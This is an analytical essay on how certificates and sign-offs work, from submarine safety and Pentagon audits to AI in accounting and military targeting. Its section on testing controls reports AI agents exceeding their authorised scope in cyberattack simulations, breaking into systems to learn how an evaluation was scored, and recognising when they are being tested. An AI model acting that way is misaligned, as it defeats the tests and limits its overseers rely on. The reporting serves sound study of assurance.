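Within two months the Navy had created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It is deliberately limited to providing "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will keep the sea out and can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Workers record every weld, inspection and pressure test on the parts that SUBSAFE covers, and sign that they followed the requirements. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence and keeps them for the life of the submarine. "Without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification," Sullivan said, no matter who did the work or how well. Reviewers independent of the workers go through the records. Auditors then check a sample of the work, including some installed equipment, and other audits check whether the shipyards and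 engineering offices follow their own procedures.

The manager in charge of building or overhauling the submarine then presents the evidence to a senior official, who certifies the submarine for sea trials. This official has not inspected the welds either. But representatives of the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, and the safety office, which runs the audits, must be in the room and agree. Neither office is responsible for the manager's budget and schedule. Any participant can stop the process over a problem until the problem is resolved, and the certifying official must discuss any dissenting opinions. A second review follows the sea trials before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

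Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. *We Will Never Forget* (Demo, 2026), a Navy article about a memorial service for the Thresher, credits SUBSAFE with preventing a similar event for more than 60 years. The Navy is praising its own programme, and better designs must account for some of the improvement. Still, the improvement is unlikely to be luck, because even if the danger had fallen to one loss every twenty years, the chance of going sixty years without one would be only about 5 percent.

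Reviews of the programme in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals. *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (Myles, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a Navy shipbuilding office was still warning its staff against complacency as they "press to support the pace needed".

A more serious weakness is that somebody can forge the evidence. For 32 years Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for steel castings that went into submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that she did this for more than 240 batches, about half of the steel that the foundry's owner, Bradken, produced for the Navy. Those batches affected 30 submarines. The paperwork showed that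 the steel had passed, so a more careful review of the paperwork would probably not have helped. In 2017 a lab employee noticed that someone had altered the test cards.

Bradken told the Navy about the altered cards but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud. It later admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). A judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts.

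Retesting a few castings would almost certainly have exposed the fraud decades earlier. If half of them had false results and the Navy had retested five at random, the chance of missing every bad one would have been (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent. Sampling is a poor way to catch three fraudulent invoices among 20,000, but it easily catches fraud this common if inspectors test the steel instead of relying on the test card.

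### Signing a statement that admits the problem

Some certificates let the signer report problems. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires the head of each federal agency to state every year whether its internal controls provide reasonable assurance. If they do not, the statement must list the material weaknesses and describe how the agency will correct them. The Secretary of Defense relies on similar statements from the heads of the military services and defence agencies. These statements work much like a company's sub-certificates.

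The Pentagon's statements have listed material weaknesses for years, and the outside auditors agree. They first audited the whole department in 2018 and have never passed it. The inspector general announced the ninth consecutive failure on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 14 of the department's 25 separately audited parts passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and that they hold 56 percent of its assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays an article from Breaking Defense, says that only 12 have passed so far and that four more should pass by February 2027, bringing the share of assets to 56 percent. The claim that most of the department's assets have now passed may therefore depend on unfinished audits.

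The department has 149 financial management systems, some running on 50-year-old code. For the latest audit, officials avoided the oldest systems by drawing samples from 61 core systems on a newer data platform. This is a sensible way to check the figures, but the old systems will remain after the department passes an audit, which it hopes to do in fiscal 2028.

So the Pentagon's statement appears to be honest, but honesty has not been enough to get the controls repaired. A listed company whose auditors could not approve its accounts year after year would lose its stock exchange listing, and its executives would probably lose their jobs. Congress can't delist the Defense Department and has continued to fund it. An official who faces no consequences for reporting a weakness has no reason to conceal it, but she may also have little reason to fix it.

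The directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also have to report any bad news. Every year each director sends the Secretaries of Energy and Defense a written assessment of the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons the laboratory looks after. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so the directors have to judge whether a weapon would work when they can't set one off to check. They rely on laboratory experiments, computer simulations, data from the old tests, and engineers who take some weapons apart each year.

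Federal law makes each director use a "red team", a group of experts who challenge the assessment. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the nuclear explosives, also review each other's work. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, writes a separate assessment. The two Secretaries may add comments but must send all of these reports to the President unchanged. Each director must also say whether an underground test is needed to resolve a problem. This makes it easier to be candid than a form that permits only a yes, because a director can describe a defect in one type of warhead without having to condemn the whole stockpile or keep quiet.

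Year after year the directors have reported that they did not need an explosive test. It is hard to say whether they were right, because the most direct way to find out would be to conduct one, which they have to do without. Their reviewers are independent but rely on some of the same evidence. Both design laboratories compare their simulations with results from the same period of testing, so both could miss a problem that appears only in much older weapons. Engineers reduce this risk somewhat by taking weapons apart to see how ageing has affected the materials.

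### Cybersecurity and aircraft safety

The Pentagon recently introduced a certificate that is closer to the corporate one. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets three levels of protection for contractors that handle certain unclassified government information. The programme went live on 10 November 2025, according to Chopra (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) describes a three-year phase-in. Every year a senior person at the contractor, the affirming official, must attest that its systems comply. Subcontractors must also submit affirmations under a contract rule in the Federal Register (2025).

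The wording is blunter than that of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. Smithers' *What the SPRS CMMC Affirmation Says* reproduces the text, in which the official attests that the systems "IS/ARE compliant" with the requirements, without the Sarbanes-Oxley qualifier "based on my knowledge". No official at a large contractor can know that every laptop has the right settings on the day she signs, so she has to rely on her technical staff as a chief executive relies on accountants. The form warns of criminal prosecution for misrepresentation and of liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. That law requires a knowing falsehood but counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so the limit on her responsibility comes from the law rather than from the statement she signs.

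Most contractors at the middle level need an outside assessor to verify their compliance, which could help protect them from lawsuits, according to *DOD's Cybersecurity Rule May Help Fend Off FCA Claims* (Lyskawa, 2025). An official who signs just after a clean assessment can point to somebody else's evidence. But outside assessments take place only every three years and the affirmation is annual, so two out of three affirmations come without a fresh outside check, and a company can change most of its software between assessments. Coalfire Federal's *Increased Risk During Annual Affirmations* (2026) says that few contractors have internal processes that would let them sign with real confidence, though Coalfire Federal sells assessments and so has an interest in saying this.

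It is too early to judge CMMC by its results, because the programme went live only in November 2025. Chopra notes that the Justice Department settled seven cybersecurity fraud cases that year, including its first against a subcontractor, but those cases almost certainly concerned earlier promises about cybersecurity. They show that the government will pursue companies over such promises, though usually the company pays the settlement and the person who signed is not penalised.

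After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia, Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania proposed in The Regulatory Review a version of Sarbanes-Oxley for aircraft makers. Chief executives would certify the safety of their aircraft and their companies' safety controls. Only lower-level engineers and managers at Boeing had taken part in certifying the 737 MAX. Blazer and Coglianese argued that prosecuting employees at that level would not change the incentives of top executives, who decide how much time and money a new aircraft gets.

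They anticipated the objection that a chief executive can't review hundreds of technical tests. They replied that she can't review every bookkeeping entry either, but she can still choose capable people, oversee the controls and set the tone. They also noted that Boeing's chief executive at the time had degrees in aerospace engineering and aeronautics and presumably knew more about aircraft than about accounting. A company director in a survey they cite said that since Sarbanes-Oxley "the CEO also wants a good audit."

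The argument about incentives is convincing, but an executive who wants a good audit also needs an auditor, and the proposal does not say who would independently test the safety controls. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the government's behalf. If they had all accepted the same mistaken assumption about how pilots would react, the chief executive could have certified the aircraft in good faith. Congress did not adopt the proposal. Since 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration has required aircraft makers to name an "accountable executive" who signs the company's safety policy, but that policy describes what the company intends to do rather than certifying that an aircraft is safe.

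### What separated the chains that held

Only three of these certificates have enough of a record to judge fairly whether the signatures could be trusted. SUBSAFE has mostly succeeded, while the foreclosure affidavits and the FBI's procedure failed in different ways. The others still help show how the designs vary.

| Certificate | How often people sign | Who else looks at the evidence | What refusing involves |
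|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure affidavit | Up to 10,000 a month for one person | In practice, nobody | Staff who objected said managers told them to continue |
| Surveillance application | Over five per working day reach the top officials | A supervisor; later, a few reviews | The agent's superiors or the court can say no |
| SUBSAFE | Once before sea trials and once after, for each new or overhauled submarine | Independent reviewers and auditors, before signing | Any of three offices can stop the process |
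| Nuclear assessment | Once a year per laboratory | A red team and, for nuclear explosives, the other design laboratory | The director can report a defect or ask for a test |
| Pentagon assurance statement | Once a year | Outside auditors | The Secretary can report weaknesses, with little consequence |
| CMMC affirmation | Once a year | Usually an outside assessor, every three years | The contractor may lose work |
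| Aircraft safety (proposed) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The more certifications an official signs, the less time there is to check each one. With 72 seconds per affidavit, even a conscientious employee with perfect records could not have checked much. An official who approved 400 AI-executed orders in an eight-hour day would have the same 72 seconds for each. Certifying a system instead of each use of it reduces the number of signatures, and the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons also have senior officials approve the weapon before it enters service. But signing less often does not guarantee that the signer has checked, as the Secretary of Defense's single annual assurance statement shows.

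Keeping evidence at the lowest level is also not enough. A rule that requires evidence works only if someone other than the person who wrote the evidence has to use it before the official signs. The FBI's rule was in some ways stricter than the Navy's, since it required a document for every statement. But a supervisor could sign the FBI's form without leaving any record of which documents he had read, and in most cases nobody outside the investigation would open the file before the court ruled. At the Navy, missing evidence holds up the submarine, so somebody will notice.

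That person also needs the standing to refuse. The foreclosure notaries were formally independent witnesses, but they worked for the companies whose documents they stamped. The Navy gave its safety office a separate chain of command, so nobody there has to explain to a superior why a submarine is late. Its reviewers were independent of the submarine's builders, but they still missed Thomas's fraud for decades because they relied on her steel test results.

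SUBSAFE has advantages that would be hard to copy. It covers a small set of physical properties that engineers can measure, and a defect such as a bad weld usually stays in place until someone finds it. Many of the designers and senior managers also go to sea aboard the submarine during its trials, so their own lives depend on the evidence. The mortgage servicers' employees who signed false affidavits did not put their own homes at risk by signing.

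The Navy can also keep a submarine in port if it fails its review, which is expensive but seldom disastrous in peacetime. A contractor loses much more if refusing to sign means losing a Pentagon contract, and the people who depend on that contract will press the affirming official to sign. The Thresher's inspectors had a better test than anyone before them and evidence that hundreds of joints might be bad, but they were allowed to use the test only as long as it didn't delay the ship.

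## Can a certificate cover work done by an AI system?

Executives already sign for accounts that AI tools have helped to prepare, and some of them don't know it. In KPMG's *Q&A with Kurt Hohl, SEC chief accountant*, a March 2026 interview, Hohl says that when he asks companies how they use AI, some tell him they are not really using it. When he presses them, he finds it in expense claims, reconciliations and three-way matches, the kind of check that confirmed the pump company's $240,000 sale. Others have never noticed the AI inside software they bought.

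The SEC has not written special rules for AI in financial reporting. The journalist Soyoung Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that Michal Dusza, one of Hohl's deputies, told a conference in June 2026 that the technology was changing too fast for such rules. Dusza offered questions instead. Does management know which AI its outside service providers use, and what assurance do those providers give about it? Who controls the data that goes into it? How often does a company update its risk assessment, now that employees at every level can build their own tools?

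In December 2026 Hohl's office issued a similar statement. (It calls AI "super intelligence", a term the SEC adopted to comply with an executive order, as National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* explains.) According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), the office found that companies mostly use AI for accounting research and reading documents, though some have begun to use it for closing the books and for internal control. The office warned that opaque systems carry different risks from older software, and said that management remains responsible for the financial statements and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. An officer therefore signs the same certification whether a clerk or an AI system produced the figures.

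The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, is further behind. In November 2025 Christina Ho, a member of its board, said that it had fallen behind on the technology and that audit firms needed guidance on validating AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). By May 2026 the board had received dozens of letters urging it to put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026). In July it named a council to advise on inspections, with automation and AI as one of three subjects, the Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports. But auditors' own AI tools still fall mostly under standards that predate them, according to CalCPA, California's society of accountants. If a company and its auditor both use tools built on the same model, both tools may make the same mistake,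 and no rule specifically requires anyone to check for that.

### Advice to a person and entries in the books

Suppose an accountant at the pump company asks an AI tool to summarise the distributor's contract, then reads the contract and decides for himself whether the $240,000 counts as revenue. If the summary is wrong, he has a fair chance of noticing. If the tool instead reads the contract and records the revenue itself, its output goes straight into the accounts that the officers certify, and no accountant can explain why the sale counted.

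Adding a human approval does not necessarily solve this. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from the committee behind the best-known control framework, defines management as relying on AI when it depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence for a control. If a tool matches entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the matches after looking only at the tool's output, management is relying on the tool, unless someone repeats the matching on every item or a sample.

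This limit is sensible because a manager who approves hundreds of the tool's matches a day without checking them adds about as little evidence as the people who signed foreclosure affidavits without reading them. Where management does rely on AI, COSO expects the company to record the model's version, its settings and the instructions staff gave it. The company must also explain how it chose its test samples and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked.

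Some problems with automated accounts predate AI. In *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify*, Shreyas Sampath (2026) describes a client whose system approved payments that met every threshold but were based on wrong data, so the client overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. A conventional program would have made the same error, since nothing in the process checked the data. Sampath is a consultant and gives no names or amounts, so the case is more an illustration than evidence.

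His more interesting argument concerns the officer's grounds for signing. In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit said an officer needs a sufficient basis to believe her certificate is accurate. When people prepared the figures, part of that basis was that she could ask them why they recorded an entry. Sampath points out that nobody can take a deposition from a model. A language model will answer if asked the same question, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe what produced the entry. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, suggests treating an AI system's account of its own reliability like an unaudited claim by management.

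Records of what the system did are better evidence. Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant at the SEC, called the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). An AI system's steps may even be easier to retrace than a clerk's, because a clerk can't replay what she was thinking months earlier. But a complete log of what the system read and wrote may still not show why it chose one entry over another.

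### What a test of a control takes for granted

If a control passes its tests in March, the company concludes that it also worked on days nobody tested it. That assumes the control works the same way each time, that the company would know if the control changed, and that it doesn't behave differently when tested.

Conventional software usually works the same way each time, so testers often try an automated check on only one transaction. A clerk is less consistent, but a random sample of her work gives a fair idea of how often she is careless.

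An AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, is more like the clerk. COSO warns that the output of generative AI is probabilistic, so processing the same invoice twice may give different results. Small differences in wording can also change the result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

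Random samples still work on such a system, but its errors may cluster. COSO gives the example of a legal team whose tool found termination clauses accurately in clean files and much less accurately in scanned faxes. Suppose 5 percent of a company's contracts are faxes, and the tool misreads 40 percent of the faxes and nothing else. Its overall error rate is 2 percent, and a random sample of 25 contracts will contain no errors about 60 percent of the time. But if one subsidiary sends everything by fax, the tool misreads 40 percent of that subsidiary's contracts. A tester would think to sample faxes separately only if he already suspected they were a problem.

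Changes to an AI system are also harder to track. Companies use change controls to track a conventional program's code, and a manager knows when a new clerk takes over. But the supplier of an AI model may update it without the customer noticing, and employees may reword its instructions or change the documents it consults. In COSO's example, a supplier's update to the text-recognition software made the clause finder less accurate. The team discovered this through its quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours.

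COSO recommends treating an AI system's instructions and settings like program code, with approvals and a version history. This is good advice, but a company can't follow it for AI it doesn't know it has.

A newer model can be better at its job and still behave worse in some respects. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on simulated cyberattacks run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra tests ran without OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, so they don't show how often customers would see this. But they do show that testing Sol would not have been enough to establish that its successor would stay within its limits at least as well.

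An AI system can start making errors when its surroundings change, even if the system stays the same. In another of COSO's cases, an accounting team used AI to record expenses before the invoices arrived, based on past billing. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly invoices, the tool failed to record the monthly expense. An experienced clerk might have called the supplier about the missing invoice. If the supplier charged $1 million a month, the month's profit would have been $1 million too high. Staff caught the omission when they analysed unusual differences in the month's figures. Even a careful record of changes to the model would not have helped, because nobody had changed it.

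A control may also behave differently under test. Ordinary software treats a test like any other input unless somebody has programmed it to cheat, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Clerks work more carefully when a tester is watching, but testers can get around this by choosing documents from earlier months, when the clerk didn't know which ones would be checked.

AI models can often tell tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to judge whether a transcript came from a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it does. Current models may well be better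 at recognising tests.

Agents can also focus on the test itself instead of the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Tests still catch some of this behaviour before release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

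These agents had far more freedom than most accounting tools. A tool that can only propose a match between an invoice and an order, for example, can't break into anything. A tester can check an AI system the same way as the watched clerk, by examining a sample of the real work it did last month. But past work contains only situations that have already come up. To find out what an agent would do in a new one, somebody has to build a test, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

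COSO lists several ways to gain confidence in an AI control, including repeating its work by hand, testing it on prepared cases, watching for unusual results, and comparing the answers of independent models. Comparing models takes little effort even at large scale, but the models may have learned from much the same text. COSO also suggests that "control failure" may need a new definition. Instead of asking whether an AI control passed or failed, a company might set acceptable limits for the control's error rate, leaks of confidential data and so on.

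### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose a way to turn such a limit into a certificate. They take their model from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians.

Before anyone tests the system, a public authority sets two values. One, δ, is the highest acceptable failure rate. The other, ε, is the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it, such as glare or scratches on the lens up to a certain severity. Levy and Perl argue that engineers cannot work out δ for themselves, because it expresses how much risk society is willing to accept. The developer then measures the system, which an outsider could also do without seeing its internal workings:

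1. Draw a random set of images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. Generate many altered versions of each image within ε. For each version, record how much confidence the system gives to its strongest wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, if necessary after rescaling them. If they do, use the curve to calculate how likely an alteration is to cause a mistake.
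4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The system earns the certificate only if the total is no higher than δ.

The margin comes from a result called Hoeffding's inequality. In its one-sided form, for n images and a chance α that the true failure rate is higher than the certified limit, it is

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 1,000 images and an α of 1 percent, the margin is about 4.8 percentage points. If the measured failure rate is 0.2 percent, the developer can claim only that the true rate is at most 5 percent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 23,000 images.

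Levy and Perl use aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as δ in their braking example, although that standard counts hours and their test counts images. A margin that small would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, and a computer testing a million images a second would need some 73,000 years to process them. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious. A simpler test that counted only passes and failures could reach one in a billion with about 4.6 billion images and no failures. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and report no results from a real braking system. For now, the method looks more useful for certifying that a tool fails less than 1 percent of the time than for certifying that it almost never fails.

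Even a modest certificate of this kind would be more definite than a Section 302 certificate, which does not specify what counts as an evaluation. If the certificate states a failure rate and the conditions it applies to, an outsider can repeat the test and perhaps refute the claim. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after a material update to the system or any change in the conditions of use. The tester would sample the new version against the same δ and ε.

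The weak point is that the limit holds only for conditions like those tested. Levy and Perl calculate overall risk by weighting each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs. Suppose glare affects 5 percent of driving and causes one failure in 1,000, a scratched lens affects 1 percent and causes one failure in 100, and electronic noise is always present and causes one in 10,000. The overall rate is

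0.05 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.0001 = 0.00025

or one in 4,000. If the manufacturer then sells the cars in a desert region, where 10 percent of driving is with a scratched lens, the rate rises to 0.00115, or about one in 870, though nobody has touched the software. Snow does not appear in the calculation at all, because nobody tested for it.

Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, raise a similar objection to claims that some self-driving cars travel further without a crash than human drivers do. People drive in all conditions, whereas the cars may drive in near-perfect ones or switch themselves off before a crash. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and brings the vehicle to a safe state. This would help, but someone would have to show that the monitor recognises conditions nobody thought to test.

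Their method also treats failures as accidents and does not measure resistance to deliberate attack. This matters in accounting, where some people want the controls to fail. If a salesman discovers a phrase that makes the contract-reading tool overlook a right of return, he can use it in every contract. A low failure rate on randomly altered contracts would not protect against this.

The method works less well on language models, on which most current agents depend. When researchers changed individual characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, the confidence scores often did not follow a normal distribution. The estimates could still be accurate. In one comparison, the method estimated a model's reliability at 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61. But the formal guarantee requires a normal distribution, so Levy and Perl would not certify the result. An agent that can recognise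 the tester's samples as a test may also fail at a different rate in actual use.

### Sarbanes-Oxley duties for AI developers

A company that buys an AI system knows less about it than the developer does. If the developer's executives had to certify the system, the customer's chief financial officer would have something like a sub-certificate from outside the company.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint published in February 2026, argues that AI developers resemble public companies before 2002, because they report on their own products' capabilities and safety, nobody independently verifies the reports, and no one is personally liable for misrepresentation. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls for developers, all modelled on the Act. It would also prohibit developers from avoiding responsibility by treating an AI system as a legal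 person that can take the blame. Similarly, the SEC's accountants will not let management shift responsibility to a supplier.

An officer who certifies that accounts are fairly presented can consult decades of accounting standards. The proposal has to deal with the lack of any comparable agreement on what makes an AI system safe enough. Accounting Today's article names three conditions for an independent audit: the auditor is independent of the company, has unrestricted access to its records, and applies a standard set by someone else. It says AI developers meet none of them, since they decide what counts as reliable, run the tests and report the results. The article goes too far in claiming that no regulator has required independent verification of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market, although legal scholars object that providers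 largely certify themselves, as Levy and Perl note.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, had already compared AI oversight with financial audit. Its *Financial Assurance* (2024) compiled suggestions from public comments, including an oversight board like the PCAOB. Another suggestion was that public companies working on AI should assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the assessment. This second suggestion follows Section 404 and does not include a personal signature. It also would not have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies in 2024. PwC, an accounting firm that could expect to sell some of the new audits, was among the most enthusiastic supporters of the comparison and called financial reporting the "gold standard".

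The most prominent step so far is a voluntary White House accord on AI, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes, and it is not legally enforceable. The executives signed the accord itself, but none of those three measures is a recurring personal certificate. Unlike a promise to have controls, a certification that they worked last quarter is a factual claim that could be false on the day the executive signs it.

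Of these three, only the preprint would require a developer's executive to sign personally. For now, a company that buys an AI system has to rely on the developer's assurances or test the system itself, usually with less access than the developer has. If the system puts a wrong figure into the accounts, the company's own officers will have certified those accounts.

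## How does approving a military order differ from certifying accounts?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, sets out a formal approval process for autonomous weapons, but not for the orders to use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A missile that homes in on a target its operator has picked is only semi-autonomous.

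Three senior officials have to approve a covered weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the weapon needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask its operator. If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, it must be tested again. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an "urgent military need", but must now notify Congress.

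The directive also requires the design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each target. If a commander satisfies himself that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, then releases armed drones over it for two hours, he may have exercised enough judgment for every attack they make.

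The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Software that chose 200 targets and assigned aircraft to them might therefore escape the directive's review, even if the missiles had to pass it. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

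Military orders pass from the President and the Secretary of Defense to senior commanders and then to lower ones, whose rules of engagement set out what they may attack. According to the Department of Defense's summary of its directive on autonomous weapons, anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not require them to certify that they have done so.

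### How close the military is to AI-executed orders

AI already shortens the time it takes to identify and strike a target, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines the targets, and that people would need confidence that AI would deliver violence only where they intended.

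In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". But Bloomberg's report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also described new targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without announcement. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

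If the official's description is accurate, an AI-executed order would go well beyond current practice. Suppose an official approved an order to disable an enemy's coastal air defences, and AI systems then chose 200 targets, decided when to hit each one, and carried out the attack. Today a person is supposed to make the critical decisions along the way. The difference may be smaller in practice, because an officer who accepts 200 recommendations in two hours has only 36 seconds for each on average.

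The rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Under his order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable and holding commanders accountable. In July, Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published update.

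Congress may set its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the directive's review into law, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require systems to record how they selected targets and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The final bill was still unsettled in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Senate language largely follows a proposal by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee when Democrats take control in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

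### Standards, repetition and time

Accounting rules leave room for judgment, but two accountants looking at the same sale will usually agree on whether it counts as revenue. The law of war gives commanders some comparable guidance. They may attack only military targets, must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. An officer can therefore often tell that an order is unlawful. But no rule specifies how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a radar station, and "appropriate" human judgment still has no clear definition.

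Small errors also matter more in war. An accountant can ignore an immaterial mistake, and an overstatement in one division may cancel an understatement in another. But if AI systems choose 200 targets and one is a school, the other 199 do not make up for it. Weeks before the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine, it announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and nobody would call that error immaterial, whatever its cause.

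A company closes its books in much the same way every quarter, so executives can compare the results with earlier ones, and testers can retest a control that failed last time. Some military work is just as repetitive. Planners in an air campaign typically produce a new schedule of flights and strikes every day, and a base that faces constant drone attacks soon has plenty of data on its defences. But an official may approve the opening attack of a war only once in a career, against an enemy whose behaviour nobody has seen in combat.

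Even repeated operations provide useful evidence only if somebody collects it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Senate draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

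The largest companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their quarterly report, and 60 days after the year ends to file their annual report. The SEC may have expected the certificate to take about five hours, but employees and auditors spend the preceding weeks looking for mistakes. Commanders who plan an operation for months can also use that time to look for mistakes, but a crew defending a ship against a missile may have less than a minute. AI is likely to reduce the time available for more decisions, because speed is one of the main reasons for using it.

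Officials can do the slow part, testing the system, before a crisis, as the directive requires. This works only if the tests keep up with the software. If a supplier released a new model every two months and a proper test took three, troops would have to use either an old model or an untested one. Trump's memorandum makes this harder because it directs agencies to provide the most advanced models "without delay". But it also requires them to ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Many companies have no such protection against updates to their accounting tools.

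### The missing auditor

No outside body examines a military order before its release the way an accounting firm examines a company's annual accounts. Military lawyers often review planned strikes, but they advise the commander, so they are more like a company's in-house lawyers than its auditor. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

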